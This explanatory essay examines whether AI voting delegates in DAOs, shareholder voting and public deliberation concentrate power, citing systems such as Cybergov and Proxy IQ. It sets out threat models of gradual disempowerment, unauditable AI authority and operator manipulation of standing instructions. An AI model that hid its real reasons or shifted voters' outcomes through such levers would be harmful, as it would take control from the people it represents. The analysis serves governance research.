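# AI delegates in voting: how to judge whether they concentrate power, and what transparency can do about it

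## What an AI delegate is and where power can collect

An AI delegate is an AI system that advises a person on votes, or casts votes for them, based on a record of their preferences. That person, the delegate's voter, may be a citizen, a shareholder or the holder of a blockchain token. Developers and researchers have proposed or tried such systems for company meetings, blockchain organisations and public deliberation, mostly because there are more votes than anyone has time to study. For example, someone who owns shares in forty companies can vote at forty annual meetings, usually on several questions at each.

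If millions of voters rely on AI delegates that a handful of companies build and run, those companies might decide outcomes that the voters think they are deciding themselves. Power is concentrated, in this sense, when a few actors can change the outcome of many votes without the voters' agreement. Whether AI delegates concentrate power depends on who controls each step between a voter's opinion and the final count.

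### One vote from start to finish

The best-documented working systems come from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold a blockchain token and vote on how to spend a common treasury or change common software. A member's vote usually counts in proportion to the tokens behind it, so large holders have the most influence. *DAO-AI* (2025), which tests an AI decision-maker on DAO proposals, cites several studies that found power was persistently concentrated in DAOs before AI delegates were introduced.

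Suppose a DAO member uses an AI delegate to vote on a request for treasury money to pay for an advertising campaign. The delegate may learn her views in an interview well before the request. Event Horizon, which runs a voting pool in a DAO called Arbitrum, described a design in which each voter tells an AI "consul" their broad wishes in a chat, and the consul represents those wishes until the voter changes them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in February 2026 that personal agents learn from a user's past actions instead, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* (2026), a post that argues for a rival scheme. Both methods produce a profile, the stored record of the voter's views. The DAO member's profile might contain two lines: keep treasury spending low, and prefer software development to advertising.

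When the request for money appears, the software sends its text to a language model, along with the member's profile and a set of standing instructions. The operator is the body that runs the delegate service and writes these instructions, such as a rule to abstain when a proposal contains no budget. The provider is the company that trains the model and usually hosts it. The model returns a recommendation with reasons. In an advisory system, the member receives the recommendation and votes herself, while in an autonomous system the software casts the ballot and her tokens count toward the side it chose.

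Cybergov is a real system of the autonomous kind. *Cybergov V0*, by its developer, Karim, describes how it votes on spending proposals in Polkadot, a blockchain network, with voting power delegated by the Web3 Foundation. It does not interview voters or build individual profiles. An hourly job looks for new proposals, and a language model with neutral instructions prepares the text. Three models then evaluate the same data under different standing instructions, which Karim set out in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5* when he applied for the delegation. One prioritises Polkadot's long-term growth, another its treasury and developer activity, and the third its security and decentralisation. If two of the three agree on Aye or Nay, the system casts that vote; otherwise it abstains. An account with limited powers submits the vote to the blockchain, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the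 files that the models read and wrote. Karim concedes that he could forge the inputs, but claims that he could not do so unnoticed.

He uses three models because of an old argument about juries. If each model reaches a sound judgment with probability *p*, and the models err independently, then a majority of the three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.6 that is about 0.65, a modest gain. If the three always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 0.6. Language models are unlikely to err independently, because their training data overlap heavily.

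### Three arrangements

The term "AI delegate" can refer to an agent that belongs to a single voter, an AI that speaks for a whole group, or one service, such as Cybergov, that votes with a large block of delegated power. These arrangements carry different risks.

The idea of personal agents comes from liquid democracy, a voting system in which each person either votes directly or gives their vote to a delegate of their choice, and can take it back. *Votiverse* (Macrini, 2026) describes a platform on which members can choose different delegates for different topics. Those delegates are people, and a popular one can accumulate many votes. In such a system, AI can just help voters find delegates with similar views, and *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises work on software that does this. The software can also be the delegate,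 and then every voter can have one that casts only that voter's vote.

That last idea goes by the slogan "one person, one bot". The argument for it is that no citizen of a large society can form an opinion on every piece of legislation, so people elect representatives every few years and hope they decide well. A bot supplied with a citizen's views could represent that citizen on each bill. César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies collective behaviour, proposed a similar system in 2018 and called it augmented democracy. He imagined software agents, each trained on one citizen's preferences, that might eventually vote on laws in place of elected politicians.

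In shareholder voting, a single firm has been able to serve many investors for decades without AI. These firms, called proxy advisers, study the questions coming up at company meetings and recommend how investors should vote their shares. Some investors let the adviser vote for them. Reuters (2026), in *Merrill Lynch, filiale de BofA, mettra fin au recours aux conseillers en vote*, reported that Merrill Lynch will end this option for its clients in January 2027. Merrill will take over the votes of clients who had delegated them to the adviser ISS, unless they opt out by 15 December. A block of votes can therefore pass from one institution to another without any action by the shareholders, and the same would be true of votes delegated to an AI service with many clients.

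Event Horizon's design falls between the two. Each voter has a personal consul, but one operator supplies all the consuls and their votes draw on one pool of tokens. Anyone judging a system that advertises personal agents should check whether they share an operator or a token pool, because the chat window may be the only personal part.

When an AI speaks for a group, there may be no individual votes to trace. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to read group members' private written opinions and produce one statement that as many of them as possible would endorse. Participants preferred these statements to ones that humans wrote. In Japan, the political party Team Mirai has a chatbot that questions a citizen about a problem and drafts a policy proposal. The party's lawmakers may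 take the proposal to the national legislature if enough citizens back it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Supercooperation'* (2026), the party receives the AI's summary only after the citizen has confirmed it. Humans still do the voting in Team Mirai's system, and the AI's influence is in drafting the proposals.

None of these systems holds office, which separates them from AI candidates and AI officials. "AI Steve", the chatbot persona of a businessman who stood for the British parliament in 2024, asked for votes, whereas an AI delegate casts them or advises on them. In 2025, Albania's government gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister, with public procurement as its field. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes a Delaware bill, due before the state legislature in January 2027, for companies that an AI agent would manage without directors or employees.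 Such an agent would run the company rather than represent a particular shareholder at its meetings, and it raises mostly different questions.

### Following instructions or using judgment

Political theory has an older use of the word "delegate" that applies across all three arrangements. In this sense, a delegate votes as the voters instruct, while a trustee uses his or her own judgment to vote for the voters' good and answers to them afterwards. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in November 1774, just after the electors of Bristol had sent him to parliament. His fellow member for the city had spoken in favour of binding instructions. Burke replied that a representative owes the voters his judgment, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He saw parliament as a place to deliberate about the interest of the whole nation, which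 members could not do if their constituents had settled the answer before the debate began.

An AI delegate can work either way, whatever its name suggests. The DAO member who wants treasury spending kept low might next face a proposal to spend a large sum repairing a security flaw that puts the whole treasury at risk. Software that sticks to her instruction would vote no, while software that reasons about what she would want if she had read the proposal would probably vote yes, and would probably serve her better. But the judgment it uses comes from the provider's training and the operator's instructions rather than from her, and there is no representative like Burke to hold to account for it. Burke's voters could at least vote him out, and he gave up the Bristol seat in 1780 when he saw that he would lose it.

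A voter who gives a plain instruction can still be handing the decision to a trustee. JPMorganChase (2026) announced a programme, with no mention of AI, in which its shareholders can give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board of directors recommends. They can override the instruction at any meeting or cancel it at no cost. Although the shareholder has formally instructed an agent, in practice the board decides how those shares vote unless the shareholder steps in. The situation is much the same with an AI delegate that has a two-line profile of its voter, since nearly everything that determines its vote comes from somewhere other than the voter.

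### Four places where power can collect

Power can most obviously collect in the number of votes that one actor holds. To bring more people into governance, Arbitrum's members lent Event Horizon's pool 7 million of the DAO's tokens, enough to make it one of the twenty largest delegates there. The pool later moved to AI agents, which Curia, another of the DAO's delegates, called "a fundamental shift that was not part of the original mandate". The tokens carried the same voting weight after the shift, but a different system now determined how they were used.

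Power can also collect in the model that delegates run on, even if nobody holds many votes. According to Mint's *Israel's election overseer on how to stop AI distorting votes*, the Dutch data-protection authority warned in 2025 that chatbots gave distorted voting advice and kept favouring two parties, sometimes against users' stated preferences. If a million voters each had a separate delegate but all the delegates ran on one such model, their votes would still lean the same way. The lean may be unintended, but it could also be deliberate, because the company behind a model can change an agent's behaviour at any time, as the political economist Andrew Hall points out in *Building Political Superintelligence*.

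Standing instructions are easier to change than a model, and they can matter a good deal. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had AI agents deliberate about policy on behalf of individuals. Agents gained influence over the result when their instructions made them more verbose or less cooperative. These instructions came from the persona that each agent represented, so the advantage went to whoever prompted well. An operator who writes one set of instructions for every agent on a service would be able to change how all of them behave at once.

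Lastly, the wording of proposals gives influence to people who control no part of the delegate. Hall used AI to make recommendations on shareholder votes and found that it reproduced professional advisers' recommendations quite well, but that small changes in a proposal's wording easily flipped the AI's recommendations. Whoever drafts the proposal could exploit that. David Altman (2026) writes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that advocacy groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives.

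A register of who holds how many votes would show Arbitrum's pool but not the other three cases. This is the main reason an assessment of an AI delegate must cover more than vote counts.

### Where AI delegates are in use in late 2026

AI delegates do cast binding votes, meaning votes that count towards an outcome without a person approving each one, but the known cases are in DAOs. In the clearest case, Cybergov, Karim reported the system's first vote on the blockchain and said that nobody intervenes from when it fetches a proposal to when it posts its reasons. It is unclear whether Cybergov was still voting at the end of 2026. Event Horizon's position is also uncertain. When Arbitrum's members voted on the pool's future, Curia wanted the pool's delegation cut to zero, while Areta, another delegate, voted to cut it to 100,000 tokens. Areta opposed removing the delegation completely, arguing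 that this would take 7 million tokens out of the votable supply and worsen the DAO's trouble reaching a quorum, the minimum turnout a vote needs. The NEAR Foundation, which supports another blockchain, has also been developing AI delegates.

In shareholder voting, AI has so far been used mainly to advise institutions. JPMorgan's asset managers have dropped proxy advisers in the United States and now have an internal AI system called Proxy IQ. Hall puts the client assets at stake at $7 trillion and presumes that humans remain involved in the votes. In January 2026, a senior official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission called AI-assisted voting recommendations a "near-term reality", according to Mondaq's *SEC And Large Banks Continue Pushback On Proxy Advisers After JPMorgan* (2026). Neither example is an agent that votes an individual investor's shares according to that investor's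 profile.

No AI delegate is known to cast ballots in a public election. Some authorities are moving to restrict even AI voting advice. Brazil's electoral court, for example, has banned AI providers from recommending or ranking candidates and parties, even when a user asks. So far, personal agents for citizens have been experiments in deliberation. One, Prabhu's study, had 746 human participants. Another, a debate system from Singapore called Habermolt, sends a user's agent into online discussions to argue for the user's views.

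About fifty researchers, developers and democracy practitioners who met in Seoul in July 2026 generally agreed that AI works best when it supports human decisions rather than making them. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that, of the 33 statements the group was polled on, the most widely shared view was that most current AI cooperation tools will fail once they are exposed to real political incentives.

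## Arguments that AI delegates would concentrate power, and the replies

People who expect AI delegates to concentrate power give four main reasons. A few AI services might replace today's few human advisers. Voters who stop deciding might lose the ability to check whoever decides for them. The values built into one model might shape a great many votes. And citizens might no longer be able to see that they count equally. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. Defenders of AI delegates also argue that power over votes is already concentrated and that software could spread it out.

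### A new oligopoly for an old one

The replacement argument is easiest to make about shareholder voting, where a few firms already have great influence. According to *Can AI be an unbiased proxy advisor*, published by the corporate governance research network ECGI, roughly 25% of mutual funds always follow the voting recommendations of one proxy adviser, ISS.

The argument is that investors hand their votes to whoever can read thousands of proposals cheaply. AI can do this more cheaply than human advisers, so investors would switch to AI. Only a few companies can build good enough models, so a few AI services would end up with the votes, replacing the current oligopoly of human advisers.

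Like Andrew Hall's test, *Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) offers some evidence that the old advisers' norms would survive. Lee and Souther gave a model the guidelines that ISS uses, and it matched the ISS recommendation on 75% of shareholder proposals. But they chose those guidelines, and another user could easily supply different ones. Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) makes the worry more precise by arguing that AI moves judgment into the design of the model, its training data, the weight it puts on each factor and the rules for overriding it. Those choices matter as much as an adviser's voting policy did, and they are harder to see.

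Brian Daly, who directs the investment management division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, hopes AI will make voting power less concentrated. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reports that he backed research on AI voting as a possible response to a proxy-adviser "oligopoly". His hope is economically plausible. Human research is expensive, so an adviser does best by selling one set of recommendations to many clients. But once a model has read a proposal, applying another client's policy to it costs very little, so a handful of models could serve thousands of investors who all vote differently.

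The weak step in the replacement argument is the inference that if there are few providers, few people will decide. This holds if clients accept whatever policy comes with the service, and many probably will, given how many funds already do so with ISS. It fails if clients write their own policies and can move them to another model. JPMorgan's internal AI system is a middle case because it reduced the advisers' influence but shifted decisions to the asset manager rather than to the people whose money it manages.

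A change of adviser might also improve the votes without spreading power. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) finds that human advisers' recommendations do not appear to raise a company's value, and that shareholders support management too often. The AI consistently found voting strategies that both the advisers and the shareholders had overlooked. Someone who cares mainly about returns could therefore welcome an AI oligopoly. However, Daly said that systems that carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

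### Losing the ability to check

The dependence argument is that people who use a delegate gradually lose control of it, even though they keep every formal right to take their votes back. To control a delegate, they have to spot votes they disagree with and then overrule or drop it. Spotting those votes takes some knowledge of the issues, and people learn about issues largely because they have to decide them. People with a delegate no longer have to decide, so they become less able to tell when it votes against their views.

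In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose AI representatives for small investors, but warn that relying heavily on such systems could lead shareholders to disengage further and, over time, make them less able to understand the questions.

A larger version of the argument applies to whole societies. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called it "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 University of Toronto working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes it as the erosion of people's collective agency while AI gradually takes over work in the economy, culture and government. The draft develops the idea in a threat model (an account of how a harm could come about) called power concentration.

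Governments answer to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour, military service and consent. States that live on oil revenue need these less and tend to be less accountable. If AI supplies much of what citizens supply now, other governments could end up in a similar position, while depending more on the companies that control the AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that, in the past, people who lost one kind of leverage could often fall back on another. When the rich captured political institutions, for example, the threat of unrest could restore some balance. The researchers fear that AI could weaken citizens' economic, ideological, political and military leverage all at once.

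This larger argument applies only partly to AI delegates. A government that needs a majority still needs one when software casts the ballots, but it may have to persuade different people. If most votes on a question pass through two or three models, a politician might gain more by pressuring the companies that provide them than by talking to voters.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why dependence could be harmful even if the delegate votes well. Legislatures can safely hand decisions to central banks or regulators because they can monitor these bodies, assess their work and take the powers back. A far more capable agent could reverse this relationship, because it would understand its principal much better than the principal understood it. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked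 power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. By this standard, a delegate service that its voters cannot effectively contest dominates them even if it has never cast a bad vote. However, Rost is writing about a superintelligent authority, and today's voting software is a much milder case.

One reply to the dependence argument is that the voters who would gain most from a delegate have little skill to lose. Someone who has never read a shareholder proposal probably hasn't learned to judge one. The argument is much stronger for a DAO member who reads every proposal today and would stop once they had a delegate.

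Another reply is that voters can judge a delegate by its record without following its reasoning. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority could be legitimate on these terms if the people under it could assess its performance independently. Suppose a delegate goes against its voter's wishes on 10% of proposals. If she reads five random proposals and compares her own view with its votes, she has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding at least one bad vote. With twenty proposals, the chance is about 88%. Few people will read twenty, but if a thousand voters read five each and someone collects the results, those 5,000 checks are plenty to measure a service's error rate.

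A few attentive voters could therefore protect the others from faults that all the delegates share, but not from a fault in one person's profile. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes an attempt to build agents that vote as their owners would after careful reading, and only an owner who does read carefully can tell whether her agent does this.

AI may also make people better at checking. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which using AI to investigate political questions improved people's knowledge about as much as an ordinary internet search did. This is good evidence against the idea that AI always dulls political judgment. But the participants were using AI to research the questions themselves, and delegates appeal to voters because they spare them that research.

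Some people expect societies to adapt to AI, as they did to the printing press. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that the time to adapt may shrink from decades to years, and that AI may weaken the institutions that would have to adapt. This seems a good reason to test for dependence early, but it is not evidence that dependence will occur.

### One model's values in many votes

Ervine (2026), writing for corporate lawyers, finds that AI models differ in how they treat contests in which dissident shareholders put up their own candidates for a company's board. Claude often gives weight to the dissidents' experience and the activists' track record. Gemini is more likely to give weight to management's wish to avoid disruption at a critical moment, although it sometimes calls for independent accountability. If most investors used the same model, its leaning could settle close contests at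 many companies.

The central-values argument generalises from cases like this. Every model has default values, which its developer shapes, and the delegate falls back on them when a voter's profile doesn't cover a question. The developer's values therefore decide some votes, but nobody can prove it because outsiders cannot reconstruct why the model voted as it did.

The effect could be large even if most profiles are good. For example, a million delegates might run on one model, with 200,000 of them having profiles that contain nothing relevant to the question. If the other 800,000 split evenly and the model tips all 200,000 the same way, the result is 60% to 40%. If the delegates were instead spread equally over five models, each independently as likely to lean one way as the other, all five would lean the same way only one time in sixteen, and on average more than half of the lean would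 cancel out. In practice, the protection from a choice of models depends on how different they are.

Two of the Toronto threat models support parts of this argument, although neither is about AI delegates. One of them, normative centralisation, concerns governments that buy AI models and get the developer's values along with them. Developers set out these values, and how a model should behave, in documents sometimes called constitutions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that buyers can often customise a model, but expect defaults to matter most where a buyer lacks the skill or the mandate to do so. Defaults matter in much the same way for a voter who has given an AI delegate only a two-line profile.

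Making models better behaved would not remove this risk, because it arises when a model does exactly what its developer intended.

The other threat model is unauditable authority. It gives three reasons why AI decisions are hard to hold to account:

- A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision, and there is no reliable way to cross-examine it.
- It can make millions of decisions, far more than courts or auditors can review case by case.
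- Trade secrets and contracts can keep investigators away from the model, its training data and its records.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that human officials can also be opaque, but point out that a court can question an official under oath.

The obvious way to keep a delegate from voting on its model's values is to give it a detailed profile of its voter's values. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall describes working with Claude to set out his political philosophy for corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a suspicion of concentrated power. He then gave his delegate a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for reasons that he recognised as his own. This shows that a delegate can argue from its voter's values on a divisive question, but not that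 the profile caused the recommendation, because a model that already leaned against such proposals would have given the same answer. Testing this would require running the same proposal with several different profiles.

Open models, which anyone with enough computing power can host and alter, offer a way to avoid the developer's control. The Toronto paper calls them a real counterweight with three limits. The hardware comes from a narrow supply chain, most buyers stick with the convenient default, and someone must still decide whose values to put in. The last limit matters less for personal delegates than for governments, since each voter could choose the values for their own delegate. For group systems, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point to experiments in which representative samples of the public drafted a model's constitution. The resulting models did about as well on safety measures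 as developer-designed ones and showed less bias.

An auditor with access to a delegate's model can rerun a decision thousands of times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human adviser, so the claim that nobody can audit a delegate is too strong. The auditor can learn much more from such tests than from the delegate's own explanation. Each test needs repeating, because Ervine found that the same model sometimes answered the same query differently. Lee and Souther did something similar by examining where their model disagreed with ISS. Disagreements were more common at companies that disclosed a governance consultant, which fits the suspicion that companies can influence the human adviser.

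### What a ballot makes visible

In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a supercomputer called Multivac interviews one citizen a year and works out from the interview who should govern. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, ask what would be wrong with a good version of Multivac, since voting is a crude measure of what people want and an AI that read everyone's opinions might do better.

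They concede that voting is crude and illustrate this with seven voters ranking three options. Four prefer *a* to *b* to *c*, two prefer *b* to *c* to *a*, and one prefers *c* to *b* to *a*. If the option with the most first places wins, *a* wins with four. If each voter instead gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, *b* beats *a* by nine points to eight. There is no single collective will for a machine to discover, since the result depends on the counting rule.

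Revel and Pénigaud's equality argument starts from the premise that political power is legitimate only if the rules for transferring it are evident to everyone, and everyone knows that they are. One person, one vote meets this condition because people decide for themselves how their preferences turn into numbers, and anyone can follow the addition. An AI that infers a people's will from their writing does not meet it, since nobody can verify that it gave each contribution equal weight. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that such an AI may inform a decision but should never bind anyone, even if it does treat people equally.

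Critics also argue that a model cannot answer for its decisions as an official can, because it has no moral responsibility for them. They worry, too, that if people came to see an AI's judgment as superior to their own, they would defer to it blindly and have no grounds for rejecting it.

This argument is strong against a system that replaces the ballots of a whole group, but it doesn't apply directly to personal delegates, which leave the ballots and the count in place. With personal delegates, any inequality arises earlier, when the software turns a person's views into a vote. Fulay and colleagues cite research in which models predicted majority groups' opinions better than minorities', and later work in which detailed personal information reduced this bias.

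Delegates that represent some voters more accurately than others could change a result without breaking any visible rule. Suppose 520 of 1,000 voters oppose a proposal and 480 support it. Delegates follow the supporters' wishes 95% of the time and the opponents' 80% of the time. They then cast yes votes for 456 supporters and 104 opponents, and the proposal passes by 560 to 440. Each voter had one ballot, and a recount would show no mistake.

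The argument is also weaker outside public elections. Shareholders and token holders vote in proportion to what they own, so their ballots never expressed equality between people. They can still ask that a delegate represent a small holder as accurately as a large one.

### The case for spreading power

Defenders of AI delegates point out that few people make decisions now. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who are critics of AI delegates, agree that public participation has long favoured organised and well-resourced groups. Asset managers vote on behalf of fund investors but know little about what each investor wants. Fulay and colleagues report that only 2% of eligible investors opted in to a Vanguard pilot that let them choose a voting policy.

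Ordinary delegation has not solved the problem. Vitalik Buterin complains that it disempowers people, because a small group of delegates ends up making the decisions while the supporters who chose them have no further say. Hall (2025), in *Liquid Democracy*, lists low participation and concentrated votes among its problems in practice. Hall and Miyazaki, in *Liquid democracy in the wild*, conclude that the most basic obstacle is low participation rather than too much delegation. They also find that systems can sustain more participation when it takes less effort to become informed. AI could reduce that effort.

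The defenders conclude from these premises that AI delegates would spread power. A delegate would reduce the time voting takes to one interview and an occasional correction. Millions of people whose views now have no influence would then have some, and the organised minority would have less.

Fulay and colleagues describe how this might work in a mutual fund. The fund asks investors about their general outlook and about themes likely to come up, and lets them explain their reasons. For each investor *i* and proposal *k*, a model estimates the probability *P*ᵢₖ that the investor would support the proposal. The fund weights each estimate by the investor's share of the fund, *v*ᵢ, so predicted support is the sum of *v*ᵢ*P*ᵢₖ over all investors. It can then split its votes in proportion to that support, or cast all of them with the majority.

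That last choice matters a good deal for the concentration of power. Suppose a fund holds 20% of a company and predicts that 55% of its investors support a proposal. If it splits its votes in proportion, it adds 11 percentage points to one side and 9 to the other, a net effect of 2 points. If it casts all its votes with the majority, the net effect is 20 points, and it votes the shares of the remaining 45% of investors against their wishes. The fund then still votes as a large block, and a small error in the model could change which way the whole block votes.

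One alternative that needs no AI is an investor assembly, in which about 150 randomly chosen investors deliberate and write guidelines for the fund's managers. Fulay and colleagues think that such assemblies reason well but include very few people and take up a lot of their time. They describe AI representatives as cheap, instantaneous, scalable and incorruptible. "Incorruptible" is hard to accept, given how easily rewording swayed Hall's AI. Elsewhere, Fulay and colleagues more cautiously suggest treating AI representation as a prelude or complement to deliberation.

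Page makes a broader case that making knowledge easier to get shifts power towards ordinary people. Citizens could have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. In Brazil, a project that activists launched in 2016 uses software called Rosie to flag and publish suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. However, Page's case depends on AI agents serving each individual's interests, and on competition, transparency and market forces limiting the AI companies' central influence. If the replacement and central-values arguments are right, this condition will fail, so his essay does more to describe what a good outcome requires than to rebut them.

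His bad scenario is surveillance. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people, and AI could do this work with far fewer people. A store of detailed political profiles would be useful to a government with the same aims, so collecting richer profiles to make delegates more faithful could also make surveillance easier.

### Where Lazar and Cuéllar draw the line

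The philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar take both sides of this dispute seriously. They ask which features of AI agents make particular harms or benefits more likely, given that many democracies are already weak. They don't try to forecast whether agents will be good or bad for democracy overall.

Their main worry about companies is that agents could become the intermediary for nearly everything people do online, and the owners of those agents would then govern much more of their users' lives than digital platforms do now. Easy switching between competing agents would greatly reduce this risk, but they doubt such a market would last without deliberate support. They also worry about governments. Officials with their own judgment can slow down a leader who abuses power, but an administration staffed by obedient agents might not.

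Lazar and Cuéllar also think agents could help people work out what they want and act on it, shield them from surveillance and manipulation, or argue for them where they lack the time or expertise to appear. Falling costs and the number of companies able to build strong models make it plausible that ordinary citizens could have such agents. Since people already delegate to lawyers, parties and elected representatives, Lazar and Cuéllar see no decisive reason to rule out delegating some things to software.

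But Lazar and Cuéllar would leave certain democratic functions to people. They think an otherwise excluded minority gets only a substitute for inclusion if software stands in for it. People who shape a common agenda together may learn to consider one another's interests, and they lose this if agents do it for them. People who lose a vote also need to see how the decision was made in order to accept it, so the procedures should be simple and transparent. Lazar and Cuéllar see democracy as mainly a fair way of settling competing claims, and they think enthusiasts for automating it mistake it for a way of finding the right answer.

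The best reply to the argument that delegates give a voice to people who wouldn't otherwise vote is that a person whose delegate votes for her has some influence over the result but hasn't taken part. How much this matters depends on the vote. Few people value the experience of voting on a company's choice of auditor, but many value taking part in a referendum, and the losers are more likely to accept its result because their neighbours took part too.

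### Compared with what?

Much of the dispute comes from people comparing AI delegates with different alternatives. Suppose a fund has 1,000 investors with equal holdings and gives each a delegate running on the same model.

AI delegates concentrate power compared with full participation. A thousand people who would have read the proposals and decided for themselves now rely on one provider, which could change many of their votes at once. All four arguments largely apply, except that equality here means equality between shares. But no fund has ever had full participation, so a critic who uses this baseline is comparing AI with an ideal.

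The comparison with actual turnout gives a different result. At the rate in Vanguard's pilot, 20 of the 1,000 investors would choose a voting policy, and the fund's manager would decide for the other 980. Delegates with good profiles would bring in the views of people who had no say before, but if the profiles were empty, the manager's power would mostly move to the provider. Whether power spreads therefore depends on how much the profiles determine the votes, which is testable.

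Suppose instead that the fund's manager follows a human adviser on every vote, as some funds do. One firm already decides for all 1,000 investors, so the replacement argument shows at most that this concentration would continue. An opponent would have to show that the AI service is worse than the firm it replaces, perhaps because it is harder to question or because many more funds share the same model. AI delegates look best when compared with this arrangement. Even so, replacing an adviser whose policy anyone can read with a model whose defaults nobody has examined would be a mistake.

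A service should be compared with what its users would otherwise have done, which varies between services. If 900 of a service's 1,000 users never voted before, it has added representation for those 900 and replaced the decisions of 100 who used to vote themselves. If 700 of them used to vote, it has mostly replaced human decisions. An evaluator should ask for these numbers before launch and again a year or two later because, if the dependence argument is right, the mix will get worse as people who would have voted lose the habit.

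The case for trying AI delegates is fairly good for most small investors, whose realistic alternative is to rely on an asset manager or a proxy adviser. But the arguments from dependence and equality are hard to answer in public elections, where a large part of the electorate would otherwise cast their own ballots.

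## Tracing who controls a delegate

To find out who controls a delegate, an evaluator can follow one vote from the voter's opinion to the final count and stop wherever someone could change it. Most systems have six such links:

- the interview, or whatever else gathers the voter's views
- the profile that stores those views
- the standing instructions
- the model
- the host, meaning whoever runs the computers and sends off the ballot
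- the aggregation rule, which turns many people's predicted preferences into votes

At each link, the evaluator asks who can change it, whether the voter would notice, and whether she could undo the change before the vote counts. The first question is about ability, because an engineer who can edit the instructions tonight has power over tomorrow's votes even if he has left them alone for a year. The deadline matters because a voter who hears about a bad vote after the meeting can correct only the next one.

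The DAO member in the earlier example has a profile that says to keep treasury spending low and to prefer software development to advertising. If someone deletes the line about advertising, she can see the change when she opens her profile and type the line back in. But the operator could add a sentence to the standing instructions that describes advertising as an investment in growth, and her delegate could start approving advertising campaigns while her profile stayed the same. She might work out what happened by studying its votes, but she couldn't remove the sentence. It would also affect everyone else on the service, so the evaluator should note how many voters share each link.

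### Proxy advisers before AI

In shareholder voting, outsiders controlled several of these links long before AI. Someone who invests through a mutual fund usually has no profile. The fund's manager votes the shares, often with advice from ISS or its competitor Glass Lewis. The two firms have an estimated 90% of the proxy advisory market, according to *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors* (Adams, 2026).

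Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, partly blames regulators for the proxy advisers' position. In 1988, the US Department of Labor stated that managers of pension plans must vote the plans' shares for the exclusive benefit of the plans' members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied a similar principle to investment advisers in a 2003 rule. Managers came to believe they should vote on everything, and the proxy advisers expanded from selling research to also supplying the voting policies and the systems for casting votes.

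A large market share doesn't prove that the two firms control the votes, because a manager can buy their data and ignore their opinions. The law firm Cooley notes in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* that large investors often adapt or override the advice. A better measure of the firms' control is how far a recommendation moves the result. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Andrew Hall cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might swing a vote by 20 percentage points, enough to take a proposal from 60% support to 40%. This figure is rough, because advisers and investors both dislike weak proposals, so some of the gap between proposals that ISS supports and those it opposes would exist without ISS. Still, a large effect is plausible if about a quarter of mutual funds always follow its advice.

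US policy in 2025 and early 2026 put pressure on proxy advisers without settling what they must do. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the SEC's chairman to review the regulations on them. The order also authorised the Secretary of Labor to consider treating them as fiduciaries, who must by law act in their clients' interests, when they advise pension plans. Adams still described fiduciary treatment as a possibility in February 2026. The SEC has also withdrawn letters indicating that an investment manager could avoid its own conflicts of interest by leaving votes to a proxy adviser.

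Managers must already vote in their clients' best interests and have procedures for material conflicts of interest, and replacing ISS with software doesn't remove either duty. Pressure on outside advisers gives managers a reason to bring the voting policy and research in-house, but doing so doesn't give the people whose money they manage any more control.

### What JPMorgan has said about Proxy IQ

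JPMorgan stopped relying on outside proxy advisers for its US votes in January 2026. In an internal memo quoted by the financial news site The Daily Upside in *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, the company claimed to be the first large investment company to do so.

Accounts differ on what JPMorgan's AI does. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich et al., 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Proxy IQ would give recommendations to portfolio managers. *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*, in The Business Times, says an unnamed source told Bloomberg that AI would "assist" with voting. *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties with ISS and Glass Lewis*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, goes further and says JPMorgan would rely on AI tools to "make voting decisions".

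J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) gives a more modest account, describing an internal tool that supports staff in making voting decisions. AI helps to assess filings, combine data and summarise research from more than 3,000 annual meetings in the United States. This matches press descriptions of Proxy IQ. Since 1 April 2026, JPMorgan has used no proxy adviser's research or data on US companies, except where a conflict of interest or a regulation requires it to hand over the vote.

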